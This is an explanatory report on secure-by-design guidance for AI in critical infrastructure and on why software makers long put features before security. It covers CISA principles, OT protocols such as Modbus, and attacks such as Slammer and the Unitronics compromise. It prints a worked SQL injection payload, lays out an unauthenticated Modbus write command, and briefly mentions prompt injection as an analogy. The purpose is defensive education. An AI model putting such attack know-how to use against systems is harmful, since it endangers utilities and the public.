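# Secure-by-design requirements for AI in critical infrastructure and the lesson of feature-first software

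## What does "secure by design" mean for AI in critical infrastructure?

Secure by design is the principle that technology makers should build reasonable protection against attackers into their products from the start and take responsibility for the result, so that customers do not have to add the protection themselves. US agencies and their foreign partners urged software makers to adopt the principle in April 2023 and extended it to makers of AI that October. It matters a great deal in critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as power, water, transport, health and communications, whose failure would seriously harm the public.

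*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes a fictional electricity company that adds an AI model to predict when its generators will fail. The company wants 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The model needs past sensor readings and repair records, and it has to process large amounts of plant data almost as soon as it arrives. The company must protect that data in storage and in transit, log every access or change, and keep false alarms rare enough that staff still act on alerts.

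The only risk named in the case is that the model predicts badly and the company replaces equipment too early. But an attacker could also alter the sensor readings to make a failing generator look healthy until it broke. Someone who copied the collected data would learn how the plant works, and CISA warns that attackers can use such data to target physical damage more precisely. The connection that carries readings out to the model might also let an intruder in. Secure by design sets out who must deal with these risks, since at least four parties could: the company that built the model, the supplier of the generator's controls, the contractor who joined the two, and the electricity company.

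An attacker usually gets in through a vulnerability, a flaw in a product that lets someone do what its owner never meant to allow. When the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch to repair the delivered product, but someone has to install it. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which makers fix flaws found after delivery and customers apply the fixes at their own expense.

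Security is also different from safety. In a plant, safety means functional safety, which is protecting people and property from physical harm by equipment. A relief valve that rusts shut is a safety problem even though no attacker is involved. Security means protecting systems and information against attackers, so a stolen password is a security problem even if it never hurts anyone. Even the agencies have used the terms inconsistently. In the 2023 guidance, CISA and its partners used "safety" for protecting customers from cyber attack, but in the 2025 guidance CISA used it only for physical harm, as the rest of this report does.

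### Why a plant is harder to repair than an office

Operational technology (OT) covers the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, includes industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems among its examples. NIST notes on its website that every critical infrastructure contains some OT. Much OT now runs on the same networks and operating systems as office IT, but operators cannot treat it the same way.

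Age is the most obvious difference. NIST puts the typical life of an office IT component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, and some OT systems stay in service for more than 20. A model that a utility buys in 2026 may take its readings from a 20-year-old controller. That controller may have no encryption, no password protection and no spare memory to add them, and its maker may have stopped issuing patches years ago.

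Even when a patch exists, installing it in a plant takes longer than on an office computer, which can restart overnight. The vendor and the operator both test the patch first, the operator schedules an outage days or weeks ahead, and some systems must be revalidated afterwards. Many industrial processes run continuously, so even a restart can interrupt production.

Errors in operational technology (OT) can also have physical effects, such as at a dam, a wastewater works or a set of traffic signals. OT programmes therefore put safety first and confidentiality last, whereas information security programmes tend to put confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. NIST states: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." For example, a login screen that keeps intruders out is unacceptable if it also keeps an operator from the controls during an emergency.

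All this makes later repair a poor plan for OT and makes the maker's work before delivery more important. NIST's experts warn that a system without enough time or money for security before deployment is unlikely to get it afterwards. They also point out that operators improve or extend an existing OT system far more often than they design a new one. This limits what security "from the start" can achieve. The maker of the generator model can build security in from the first day of its project, but the plant that receives the model already has older equipment, and a well-made model does not make the old controller next to it secure.

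### CISA's definition and three principles

CISA and its partners call a product secure by design when it is "built in a way that reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" seeking access to data, devices and the infrastructure behind them. The word "reasonably" matters because the agencies accept that such products will still have vulnerabilities. They ask makers to study the likely threats before development, put protections into the product's blueprint, and rank security ahead of new features and speed to market.

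Three principles for makers go with the definition. CISA gave them their present short wording in October 2023, in the update that brought in makers of AI systems and models:

- **Take ownership of customer security outcomes.** The maker judges its product by whether customers stay secure when they use it, and changes the product if they do not. In the generator case, a maker could not simply print a warning about unsafe connections in the manual and consider the matter closed.
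- **Embrace radical transparency and accountability.** The maker publishes complete and accurate notices about its flaws and shares what it learns from customers' installations. CISA cautions against reading a long list of published flaws as a bad mark, since it can also be a sign that the maker looks hard. For AI in plants the agencies want something more, namely that a vendor also tells customers when it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
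- **Lead from the top.** Senior executives make security a business goal, pay for it and reward the teams that deliver it. An engineer may know that a remote connection is unsafe, but it takes an executive to move the release date.

The principles are voluntary. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described the guidance as a step towards the Biden administration's larger aim of making software companies liable for vulnerabilities. CISA later invited software makers to sign a public pledge. In November 2023, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) and its partners published the first international guidelines for secure AI development, which repeat the three principles almost unchanged.

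In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring, both CISA staff at the time of writing, set out CISA's argument for applying the rules for ordinary software to AI. They hold that AI is a type of software and that its makers owe customers the same care, from the first idea to the product's retirement. They concede that AI has some problems of its own, such as carefully altered inputs that can make a model misread what it is shown. But an attacker who wants a false output can also break into the computer that runs the model, using well-established methods, and Lai and Spring think the AI-specific problems matter mainly once that easier route is closed.

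This makes sense as a priority, but it doesn't quite fit the definition, which is about attackers gaining access. Someone who tampers with a vibration sensor can make the model give the wrong answer without entering its software, even though the model works exactly as its maker intended. A maker who takes ownership of outcomes would have to care about that case, even if the definition alone might not require it.

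### Secure by default, and the operator's share

Secure by default is a narrower idea. It means that a product is safe to use as delivered, without extra settings or extra cost. CISA compares it to the seatbelt, which comes with every new car and which no buyer has to negotiate for. In practice CISA expects makers to include multi-factor authentication, logging and single sign-on in the basic price. (Multi-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and single sign-on lets staff use one managed account for many systems.)

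A product can be secure by design without being secure by default, or the reverse. Suppose the generator model comes with sound encryption and full logging, but the vendor ships both switched off and charges for the logs. Most customers will never have that protection. Another product might ship with every setting in its safest position but have code full of flaws, so it is secure only until somebody finds one. Defaults matter more with AI because some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection for it to work. The agencies advise operators to ask whether the product can run on their own premises and to insist on control over switching AI features off. Connecting a device to the internet for an AI feature the customer did not ask for seems like a poor default, even if the feature itself is well written.

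Under CISA's principles, the maker and the operator share responsibility for keeping attackers from using the generator model. The maker is responsible for the product, and the operator for how the plant uses it, including what the model can connect to and what happens when it fails. The supplier of the controls and the contractor fall somewhere in between, and CISA tells operators to settle each party's duties explicitly. Secure by design is meant to take the burden off the customer, yet the 2025 guidance on AI in OT addresses operators, who are the customers, and advises them to "demand" secure products from their vendors "where possible". A large utility can perhaps do that, but a small water company seems less likely to be able to dictate terms to an AI maker.

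### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which arranges devices in levels from the physical process up to the business offices. CISA and its partners use the model to show where AI is likely to appear.

Level 0 holds the field devices, which are sensors that measure a process and actuators that move something in it. On the generator, these would include temperature and vibration sensors. They mostly supply data to models that run elsewhere.

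Level 1 consists of local controllers, small industrial computers that each regulate a single process, for example by opening a valve or tripping a breaker. Some newer controllers run compact, pre-trained models that can spot an anomaly, balance a load or help keep the equipment in a known safe state. Level 2 consists of the screens and supervisory software that staff use to monitor and control a process. A model at this level can search incoming data for early signs of trouble and alert the operator.

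Level 3 covers a whole site and includes the historian, a database that keeps the plant's readings over time. The generator model belongs at this level because it needs long records from many sensors to forecast a repair. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where a utility might use a language model to improve how it plans and documents maintenance, possibly with data exported from the plant.

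Predictive models generally work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. NEETRAC (2026), a research centre for the electricity industry, interviewed two utilities this year, and both fit this pattern fairly well. One had used machine learning since 2018 and the other for decades, for work such as forecasting, while their language models mostly served office tasks and questions about documents. But some of those were plant documents, and a technician who gets a wrong answer about a procedure may manually apply it at level 1.

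A level therefore shows where the software runs, which is a weak guide to the harm a wrong answer could do. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a planning aid for electric utilities, instead sorts AI uses by the seriousness of their consequences, in four grades from low to highest. The two schemes are more useful together than alone.

Operators also have the least visibility at the lower levels. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. About half had detection tools made for OT, but only 20% reported full visibility at level 3, and 10% at level 2. If someone tampered with the readings that feed the generator model, many operators would have little chance of noticing it at the source.

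### How much AI do operators already use?

Nobody seems to have a good figure. The most relevant one comes from the same survey, because Christopher asked specifically about OT environments. Fewer than one in five respondents had newly deployed or significantly expanded AI for anomaly detection or predictive maintenance in the previous 12 months. Half had done so with tools that list the devices on their network, a more basic need. The result excludes anyone who installed a model earlier and left it alone, so it reflects recent growth and is a poor guide to total use. The sample is also mixed, with 20% of respondents working in energy and 16% in information technology.

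Surveys of utilities give much higher numbers, and they contradict each other. National Grid Partners, the investment arm of a utility, surveyed 166 utility leaders in the summer of 2025. According to Enlit (2025), 96% of them called AI a strategic priority and 4% had a mature, well-funded programme. T&D World's *AI at the Grid Edge* reports that Itron, which sells metering and grid technology, found in the same year that 41% of utilities had "fully integrated" AI, data analytics and grid-edge intelligence. Utilities could have answered both surveys honestly, because "mature and well-funded" is a high standard, and a utility with good analytics and hardly any AI might still choose Itron's "fully integrated" answer. Itron also has a commercial interest in the result.

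The closest figure for the generator case comes from L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, which reports that 53% of utilities use tools for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. It also reports that 62% use AI to forecast demand. These figures are plausible because utilities have long worked with such methods, though "use" can mean one trial at one site. S&P Global asked energy and utility companies which types of AI they had fully integrated, and 35% named generative AI, 27% AI agents (systems that take actions through tools) and 23% pattern recognition. The question covered the whole organisation, so an agent in the billing department counts as much as a model in the control room, and the results don't show that agents run more of the grid than predictive models do.

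The surveys suggest that prediction and forecasting are ordinary tools in many utilities and that language models are spreading quickly through their offices. None of the figures separates models that advise operators from models that act on equipment, although a security engineer would most want to know that distinction. It is also not always clear who inside a utility would know. In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), 43% of respondents named divided ownership between IT and OT departments as a major obstacle to adopting AI, so a utility may have to work out which department is responsible for the generator model before it can put the question to the maker.

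## Why did software makers put features before security?

Software makers put features first mainly because the market rewarded whoever shipped early and left other people to pay for most of the damage from attacks. Ignorance of the danger was a much smaller factor. By the mid-1970s, researchers working for the US military had described the danger, broken into commercial systems to demonstrate it and published advice on avoiding it. Customers could also buy an operating system (the software that controls what every other program on a computer may do) designed with security as a main goal.

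### The early warnings

In the 1960s large computers began to serve many people at once through terminals, so a stranger could run programs on the machine that held someone else's data. A task force under Willis Ware of the research organisation RAND began studying the problem for the Pentagon in October 1967. Its findings appeared as the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report. The task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, where every user had a security clearance and guards protected the terminals and communication lines, but not an open one with uncleared users at unguarded terminals. It wanted designers to build controls into the system "before the fact", and it expected that the computer industry would eventually have to supply them.

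Most commercial designers probably couldn't read this advice at first, because the report stayed classified for nine years (Ware, 2000, *Historical Document Up on RAND Site*).

The next warning, James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), was public from the start. The US Air Force had asked a panel of experts what it would take for a single computer to serve people with different clearances. The panel found that designers of commercial systems had planned for users' mistakes but not for deliberate attacks, which they thought unrealistic among business customers. It saw little chance of adding security later to a system that had started without it.

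The panel also called patching known faults "futile" as a way to keep users with different clearances apart. Testers can show that a flaw exists, but they cannot show that none remain, so nobody knows when the patching is finished. The panel described one large system whose user and manufacturer made over 250 changes after a successful break-in. The repairs took 10 to 15 person-years of work over six months, yet the next team of testers got in with less than one person-week. This is a single case and the panel didn't name the system, but it added that no team of testers it knew of had yet failed to break into a system.

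The panel then estimated that breaking into a system as delivered would cost an attacker under $3,000. Repairing the known flaws would cost the owner about $500,000 but raise the attacker's cost to only $8,000. Rewriting selected parts, for $1.5 million to $2.5 million, would raise that cost to at least $100,000, and a complete redesign, for about $10 million, would keep the attacker out. The first two estimates drew on experience with real break-ins. The last was a forecast by a panel that was recommending that the Air Force pay for such a design.

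The study contained an early description of a buffer overflow, a flaw that became notorious in the 1990s. Shostack + Friends (2008), a security blog, quotes a passage about code that failed to check addresses in memory, which let a user overwrite part of the controlling program and take over the machine. In a buffer overflow, a program copies data into a space in memory without checking that it fits, and the excess overwrites whatever lies next to it. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the computer run the attacker's instructions. Buffer overflows are a vulnerability class, a group of flaws that share one cause and that a design change can remove together.

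In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave designers a set of general principles that don't depend on the technology of the time. Wagner's *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarizes each in a line. "Least privilege" means that a program gets only the powers its job requires. For example, the generator model from the electricity company's case could read past sensor data but could not send commands to a controller. "Fail-safe defaults" means that the system refuses access unless someone has granted it, which is close to what CISA now calls secure by default. Other principles include keeping the protection simple and checking every attempt at access.

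### Multics, where security came first

Multics began in 1965 as a design for a computer utility, a large machine that many customers would pay to share. Some of those customers might be rivals, so its designers had to protect them from each other. Karger and Schell, who had helped test its security for the Air Force in the 1970s, revisited the results in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). They found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems, although by 2002 buffer overflows were among the most common ways to break into a computer.

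Part of the reason was the programming language. The Multics team wrote most of the system in PL/I, which requires the programmer to set a maximum length for every string of text. The program cuts off the excess if it later copies in something longer. In C, the language behind much later software, a string ends at a marker, and the programmer has to remember to check that it fits to prevent an overflow. Karger and Schell thought that avoiding overflows took a lot of work in C, whereas a PL/I programmer would have to work very hard to create one.

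The hardware helped in three ways:

- It could mark an area of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there, so instructions that an attacker had smuggled in as data would not work.
- It divided memory into segments. A program that wrote past the end of one caused an error and did not spill into the next.
- The stack, where a program keeps temporary data and the address it must return to, grew in the opposite direction from most later machines. An overflow there ran into unused space and missed the return address.

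These features made overflows much less likely, though still possible. Multics probably also faced fewer attackers than Windows did later, so its clean published record is weaker evidence than it looks. Multics was certainly not secure, since removing one class of vulnerability had left others. Karger and Schell broke into it and planted a trap door, a hidden way in, on the development system at MIT. Honeywell, which sold Multics, then unknowingly delivered the trap door to a computer at the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after Karger and Schell published a report that hinted at it.

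Honeywell had at first declined to strengthen Multics because it considered the system secure enough, and the Air Force ordered the tests to show otherwise. The improvements that followed went to every customer as part of the standard product, so anyone who wrote applications for Multics had to make them work with the new controls. On other systems, stronger security was an optional extra that many application developers did not know existed.

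The industry did not follow this example. As small computers spread, developers decided that a machine with one user needed less protection, which Karger and Schell consider a mistake that still caused trouble decades later. In August 1976 the Air Force, the customer with the most to lose, also ordered an end to its computer security work, including a project to rebuild Multics around a small core that experts could verify. Karger and Schell say that the work was going well and cost little by military standards, but Schell had managed the 1972 study for the Air Force, so he is not a neutral judge. They report that by 2002 vendors said buyers would not pay for high security, while buyers said no mainstream product had offered it, and both claims could have been true.

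### Why the market rewarded haste

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity comes from bad incentives at least as much as from bad technology. (He is not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 study.)

Ross Anderson's argument starts with network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. When developers came to believe that the PC would outsell the Mac, they wrote programs for the PC first. The extra programs attracted more buyers, who attracted more developers. Software also costs a great deal to create and almost nothing to copy, so competition on price alone would push the price towards zero. Makers therefore keep customers through lock-in, the cost and trouble of switching to another product. Together, these three features tend to leave one firm with most of the market. This gives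 makers a strong reason to release products early, and Anderson considered it "perfectly rational" in many such markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

Adding security takes time in such a race, and it can also put off application developers. A maker of operating systems has to win them over, and access controls make their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 came with little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with an administrator's full powers, which often made the controls irrelevant. Anderson and Moore write in *Information Security Economics* that once a maker dominates its market, it may add more security than customers need, in a form that makes it harder for them to leave.

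Buyers could stop software makers from putting features first by paying more for secure products, if they could tell which products were secure. Ross Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof to show what happens when they can't. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons reach the market, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers have a similar problem, because they can see a new feature but not a missing check on a buffer. Anderson and Moore think software can be even worse than a lemons market, since the maker often doesn't know how secure its product is either.

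Finally, people tend to guard a system badly when someone else bears the loss. Ross Anderson compared how banks in different countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. American banks spent less on security than the European ones and still suffered much less fraud, apparently because they had a reason to spend the money well. The countries surely differed in other ways, so this comparison can't settle the matter, but it fits the general pattern. A software maker whose flaw shuts down a customer's plant is in much the same position as the British banks were, because the loss falls on the customer.

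Shipping first and repairing later also assumes that the repairs will catch up, and Ross Anderson doubted it. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, which is only 1% of the total and will probably not include the attacker's bug. (Ross Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10%, but that looks like a slip, because his own rates produce the lower figures.)

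The calculation treats bugs as independent, so that different testers tend to find different ones. Defenders may fare better with real software. Anderson and Moore cite research by Andy Ozment which found that people were likely to rediscover the same flaws in FreeBSD, another operating system. Ross Anderson also suggested that if half of the serious bugs were stack overflows, a new compiler (the tool that turns a programmer's code into a working program) might remove all of those overflows at once.

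### A race between two firms

An invented example shows how these incentives work together. Two firms are preparing rival products for a market worth 100. Each can skip the security work and release early, or do the work and release late. If only one releases early, it takes 80 and the other takes 20. If both choose the same timing, they take 50 each. Each product released early causes harm of 40, of which its maker bears 5 and other people bear 35.

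| | Firm B is slow | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is slow | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 20, B gets 75 |
| Firm A is fast | A gets 75, B gets 20 | A gets 45, B gets 45 |

If firm B takes care, firm A earns 75 by rushing and 50 by taking care. If firm B rushes, firm A earns 45 by rushing and 20 by taking care. Firm A therefore earns more by rushing whatever firm B does, which makes rushing a dominant strategy. Firm B faces the same figures, so both firms rush and earn 45 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had taken care. People outside the firms lose more than the firms do, because the two products cause them 70 in harm.

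Now suppose the maker bears a larger part of the harm, *h*. Against a slow rival, haste earns 80 − *h* and care earns 50. Against a fast rival, haste earns 50 − *h* and care earns 20. Care earns more in both cases, and so is the dominant strategy, once the maker bears more than 30 of the 40 in harm. Below 30, both firms would still rush. If the maker bore 20, for example, each firm would end up with 30.

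Better-informed buyers could have the same effect. Suppose they could recognise the safer product, and enough of them waited for it that a slow firm kept more than 45 of the market against a fast rival. Taking care would then be a firm's better choice whatever its rival did, even if makers still bore only 5 of the harm. A larger advantage for the faster firm would have the opposite effect. If that firm took 95 of the market and left 5, a maker that bore all 40 of the harm would still do better by rushing, by 55 to 50 against a slow rival and by 10 to 5 against a fast one. The amount of harm a maker would have to bear before care became the better choice therefore depends on how much of the market goes to the first firm to arrive.

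### Gates's memo of January 2002

Microsoft was the clearest winner of this kind of race. On 15 January 2002, its co-founder and chairman, Bill Gates, sent all its full-time employees a memo, which appears in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates wrote that Microsoft had made its products attractive by adding features and by making its platform "richly extensible", meaning easy for others to build on. He told staff that from now on, when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security." He wanted computing to become as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony.

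Gates had commercial reasons to write this. The Los Angeles Times' *Gates Urges Top Priority for Product Security* describes a serious hole in Windows XP, then Microsoft's newest operating system, that had prompted a rare public FBI warning the month before. Business customers were starting to choose software based on security. An expert panel had just suggested that lawmakers consider ending software companies' special protection from product liability lawsuits.

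The memo supports part of Ross Anderson's account. Gates wrote that Microsoft had offered features and extensibility in the past, and extensibility is what outside developers want from a platform. But he didn't say that the company had knowingly sacrificed security to get ahead of competitors, and an executive announcing a new direction has some reason to exaggerate how much it differs from the old one.

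Microsoft's products are better evidence of its choices. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), a reply by security experts to the memo, listed several features that Microsoft had switched on for people who had not asked for them. E-mail was once plain text and could not carry a virus, but Microsoft's mail programs began automatically running commands embedded in messages, which allowed viruses such as Melissa and LoveBug. Its web server package also installed other servers that the customer might never use, and the Code Red attack succeeded even on Windows machines that nobody was using as web servers.

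Gates cited the changes to Outlook, Microsoft's e-mail program, as a good example of the new priority. The Register argued that Microsoft had made these simple changes only after years of public humiliation. The memo also promised secure-coding training for all developers and a security review of Windows.

### The case for shipping early

In *Security Economics*, Ross Anderson (2012) repeated that Windows was insecure because Microsoft had to attract developers in its races against the Mac and OS/2, a rival operating system. He never blamed carelessness. Users also got more programs sooner because of those races, and a large common platform was useful to them because so many other people used it. These gains are hard to measure, and the two-firm example leaves them out. If each early product were worth an extra 50 to its users, that gain would outweigh the harm of 40, and slowing both firms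 down would leave people worse off overall.

For a long time, putting features before security probably did little harm. Anderson recalls that the early Internet was open only to academics, "so there were no attacks", and that criminals arrived in force after the dotcom boom. "No attacks" may be too strong, but the general point seems right. Delaying a word processor in 1985 to protect it from remote attackers would have benefited customers very little, since most had no connection through which an attacker could reach them.

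The benefits of an early release are a good defence of the original choice to put features first, but a weaker defence of keeping to it for so long. The danger of connecting computers was known by 1972, when James Anderson and his panel warned that someone who controlled one computer in a network might compromise the whole network. The benefits of releasing early came mostly at the start, while the harm grew as the same software went online. By then the choice was hard to reverse. Most Windows applications ran with an administrator's powers, and if Microsoft had suddenly removed those powers, many of the programs that had attracted customers to Windows would probably have stopped working.

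## How did insecure software and controllers stay in service for decades?

Insecure software and controllers stayed in service mainly because the known remedies suited new products, while the old products still worked and were expensive to replace. For at least 20 years, engineers have had design changes that eliminate two of the most common classes of software flaw. Plants have been harder to secure because their equipment lasts for decades, operators can seldom stop it, and manufacturers have kept unsafe features so that new devices work with old ones.

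### Two flaws that a design change can remove

Buffer overflows persist in languages such as C because the programmer has to remember to check that data fits. Suppose a controller's program sets aside 16 bytes of memory for a device's name, and someone sends a 40-byte name. The last 24 bytes overwrite the memory next to it and may replace the address to which the program should return with the address of the sender's instructions.

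Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, automatically check that data fits in the memory reserved for it. If it does not fit, the program stops or reports an error, so a programmer cannot cause an overflow by forgetting to check. The *Secure by Design Alert* on buffer overflows, issued by CISA and the FBI in 2025, calls these flaws "unforgivable", partly because the remedies are well known.

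Memory-safe languages don't prevent every flaw, because developers can switch off some of the checks and a program may still depend on an older library full of unsafe code. Rewriting a large product also takes a lot of work, so CISA recommends using these languages for new code first, as Google's Android team has done since 2019, and moving the most exposed old code later. Until then, makers can add partial protections, such as compiler settings that detect some overflows as they happen. Plants run a lot of old code, and under this plan the oldest code tends to keep its flaws the longest.

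SQL injection has a different cause. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases, and the flaw appears when a program mixes a user's text into such a command. Suppose a utility's maintenance website lets staff look up repairs by typing a pump's number. If someone types P7, the program pastes it into a command:

`SELECT * FROM repairs WHERE pump = 'P7'`

An attacker types `P7' OR 'a'='a` instead. The quotation mark after P7 ends the pump's number early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command:

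`SELECT * FROM repairs WHERE pump = 'P7' OR 'a'='a'`

Because "a" always equals "a", every row meets the condition and the attacker receives every repair record. Other insertions can change or delete records.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The developer writes the command in advance, with a placeholder where the pump's number will go, and the program sends the number separately. By then the structure of the command is fixed, so the database simply looks for a pump with the odd name `P7' OR 'a'='a` and finds none. Some developers try to filter out dangerous characters instead, but attackers can often get around the filter. (Prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions placed in material it reads, also involves a confusion of data with commands.)

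MySQL, a widely used database, has supported parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, since 2004. Yet CISA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) responded to a campaign in which attackers exploited this flaw in a file-transfer program and affected thousands of organisations. A parameterised query is hardly more work to write than an unsafe one, so the extra effort alone cannot explain the delay. Buyers can't see which type of query a product uses, and one careless line among thousands can leave it vulnerable. CISA wants software makers to enforce parameterised queries through shared code libraries and automatic checks, so that security does not depend on each developer remembering to use them.

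### Why a Modbus controller obeys any command

Neither remedy would help with Modbus, because its weakness is part of the design. Modbus is a protocol (a set of rules for messages) that many industrial devices use to exchange readings and commands. The controller maker Modicon published it in 1979 for devices joined by serial cables. A later version, Modbus TCP, carries much the same messages over ordinary computer networks.

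The commands mostly read or change registers, which are numbered places in a controller's memory. Suppose register 40 holds the speed setting of a pump. A complete Modbus TCP message to set it to 900 has only 12 bytes:

| Part of the message | Bytes | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction number | 2 | 1 | Matches the reply to the request |
| Protocol number | 2 | 0 | Marks the message as Modbus |
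| Length | 2 | 6 | Gives the number of bytes that follow |
| Unit number | 1 | 17 | Identifies the device |
| Function code | 1 | 6 | Means "write one register" |
| Register address | 2 | 40 | Identifies the register |
| Value | 2 | 900 | Gives the new setting |

The controller checks that the message has the right form and that the register exists, then changes the setting. No part of the message holds a password, a signature or anything else that only an authorised sender could produce. A command from a stranger can therefore be identical to one from the control room. The serial version ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message, but anyone can calculate it, so it catches only accidental errors.

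Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* that an attacker can also read Modbus traffic, because it is unencrypted, and forge a controller's replies. In the electricity company's case, those replies could include the vibration readings for the generator model.

The design made sense when a sender had to be inside the plant and connected to the cable. It makes much less sense on the internet, where Rodda and Mavroudis found 68,243 OT devices using Shodan, a search engine for connected equipment. Modbus TCP was the most common of the 15 protocols they searched for. The total includes some decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Shodan recognises only those with known signatures. Many of the real devices may do minor work, but none of them should normally be open to strangers.

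### What OT:ICEFALL found

Modbus is an old protocol that may have survived because so many companies had adopted it. OT:ICEFALL, a study by the security company Forescout, suggests that Modbus's weakness is common. CISA (2022) described the study as a report on 56 vulnerabilities from "insecure-by-design practices" and published advisories for the affected products.

*Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) reports 53 flaws in 45 product families from ten large makers. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* page gives higher totals, 61 flaws and 13 makers, because the company found more before it ended the project in 2023.

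The researchers recorded the messages each product exchanged and reverse-engineered its software to interpret them. They then checked whether the product verified who sent a command, protected secrets and detected tampering. A second person confirmed each finding, and the makers could object. The researchers accepted a maker's view in fewer than five cases and published more than ten findings over a maker's objections.

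Every product had at least one trivial vulnerability. More than a third of the flaws exposed passwords or other credentials, for example by sending them unencrypted. Only 51% of the devices required any authentication for updates to their firmware (the software built into a device), and 78% did not check for a cryptographic signature showing that the update came from the maker. None of the systems checked signatures on control logic, the program a controller follows to run the process. A physical switch that blocks reprogramming during normal operation would have helped, but only 17% of the devices had one with separate positions for running and programming.

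The makers had also written all the firmware in assembly language, C or C++, none of which prevents buffer overflows automatically.

These percentages can't be generalized to all OT, because Forescout chose products that were common among its own customers. It also sells tools for monitoring such equipment, so it benefits when buyers worry about the equipment's security. The individual flaws are better evidence than the rates, since the makers had a chance to dispute them. Forescout notes that researchers in Project Basecamp had called OT "insecure by design" a decade earlier, so the makers had plenty of warning.

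### Three attacks

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm infected the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Slammer copied itself from one computer to another by exploiting a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server 2000. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2003), the plant owner's firewall blocked the kind of traffic that Slammer used, but a consultant had connected a data line behind the firewall, and the worm came in through that line from the consultant's company.

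The worm's copies flooded the network until the plant's computers could no longer communicate. Operators lost a display of key safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. The NRC had also warned owners in February 2002 about connections that bypass their defences, but the company's IT staff dealt with the warning and did not tell the plant's engineers.

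The NRC did not consider the event significant, because control and protection functions kept working. The plant had also been shut since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over the reactor vessel, according to CBS News. Edward Markey (2003), a member of Congress, asked the NRC what would have happened in a running plant, and wrote that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". His question was fair, since operators use those displays to follow pressure and temperature during an accident. The case shows that an attack on office software can reach a plant, but it is poor evidence of how much harm would follow.

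Twenty years later, attackers did not need a programming error. On 25 November 2023, the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, reported that someone had compromised its equipment. CISA (2023) and its partners blamed a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group was attacking controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The controllers were open to the internet, and MeriTalk reports that the agencies thought the attackers had probably used the maker's default password. iTnews' *US water facilities under attack, cyber agency warns* gives the password as "1111".

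The attackers mostly replaced the display on the controllers' screens with an anti-Israel message, though CISA warned that they might have gone further in some cases. WaterISAC (2023), which shares security information among water companies, reported that the agencies were investigating similar activity in several states. The operators could have changed the password or taken the controllers off the internet. But the maker could have protected all of them at once by making the controller secure by default, so that it refused remote connections until someone set a new password.

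In 2024, attackers used the FrostyGoop malware to send Modbus commands that switched off heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings. Rodda and Mavroudis trace the attack to the protocol's lack of authentication. The attackers still needed a way to send messages to the equipment, but after that they could give it ordinary commands.

Of these three attacks, only Slammer exploited a flaw that an ordinary patch had already fixed. Unitronics could ship its next controllers with safer settings, but owners still had to secure existing ones themselves. Modbus is even harder to fix, because a controller that required authentication would reject commands from older devices that could not authenticate.

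### What kept the flaws in place

Siemens ran into this compatibility problem with S7, the protocol for its own controllers. In 2014 it added encryption and authentication to newer models through a firmware update. The older S7-300 could not use the new version and remained open to forged commands. An owner with both kinds of controller could replace the old ones early or keep using the unprotected protocol alongside the new one.

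Some manufacturers do not regard these leftover weaknesses as flaws. Wetzels and colleagues found that Yokogawa's STARDOM controllers did not check signatures on firmware, but Yokogawa refused to give the problem a CVE number, the usual label for a publicly known vulnerability. Emerson took the same position on several findings. Operators who rely on official notices may therefore never hear about a serious flaw, and may use one of their few planned shutdowns to fix a minor one that has a CVE number.

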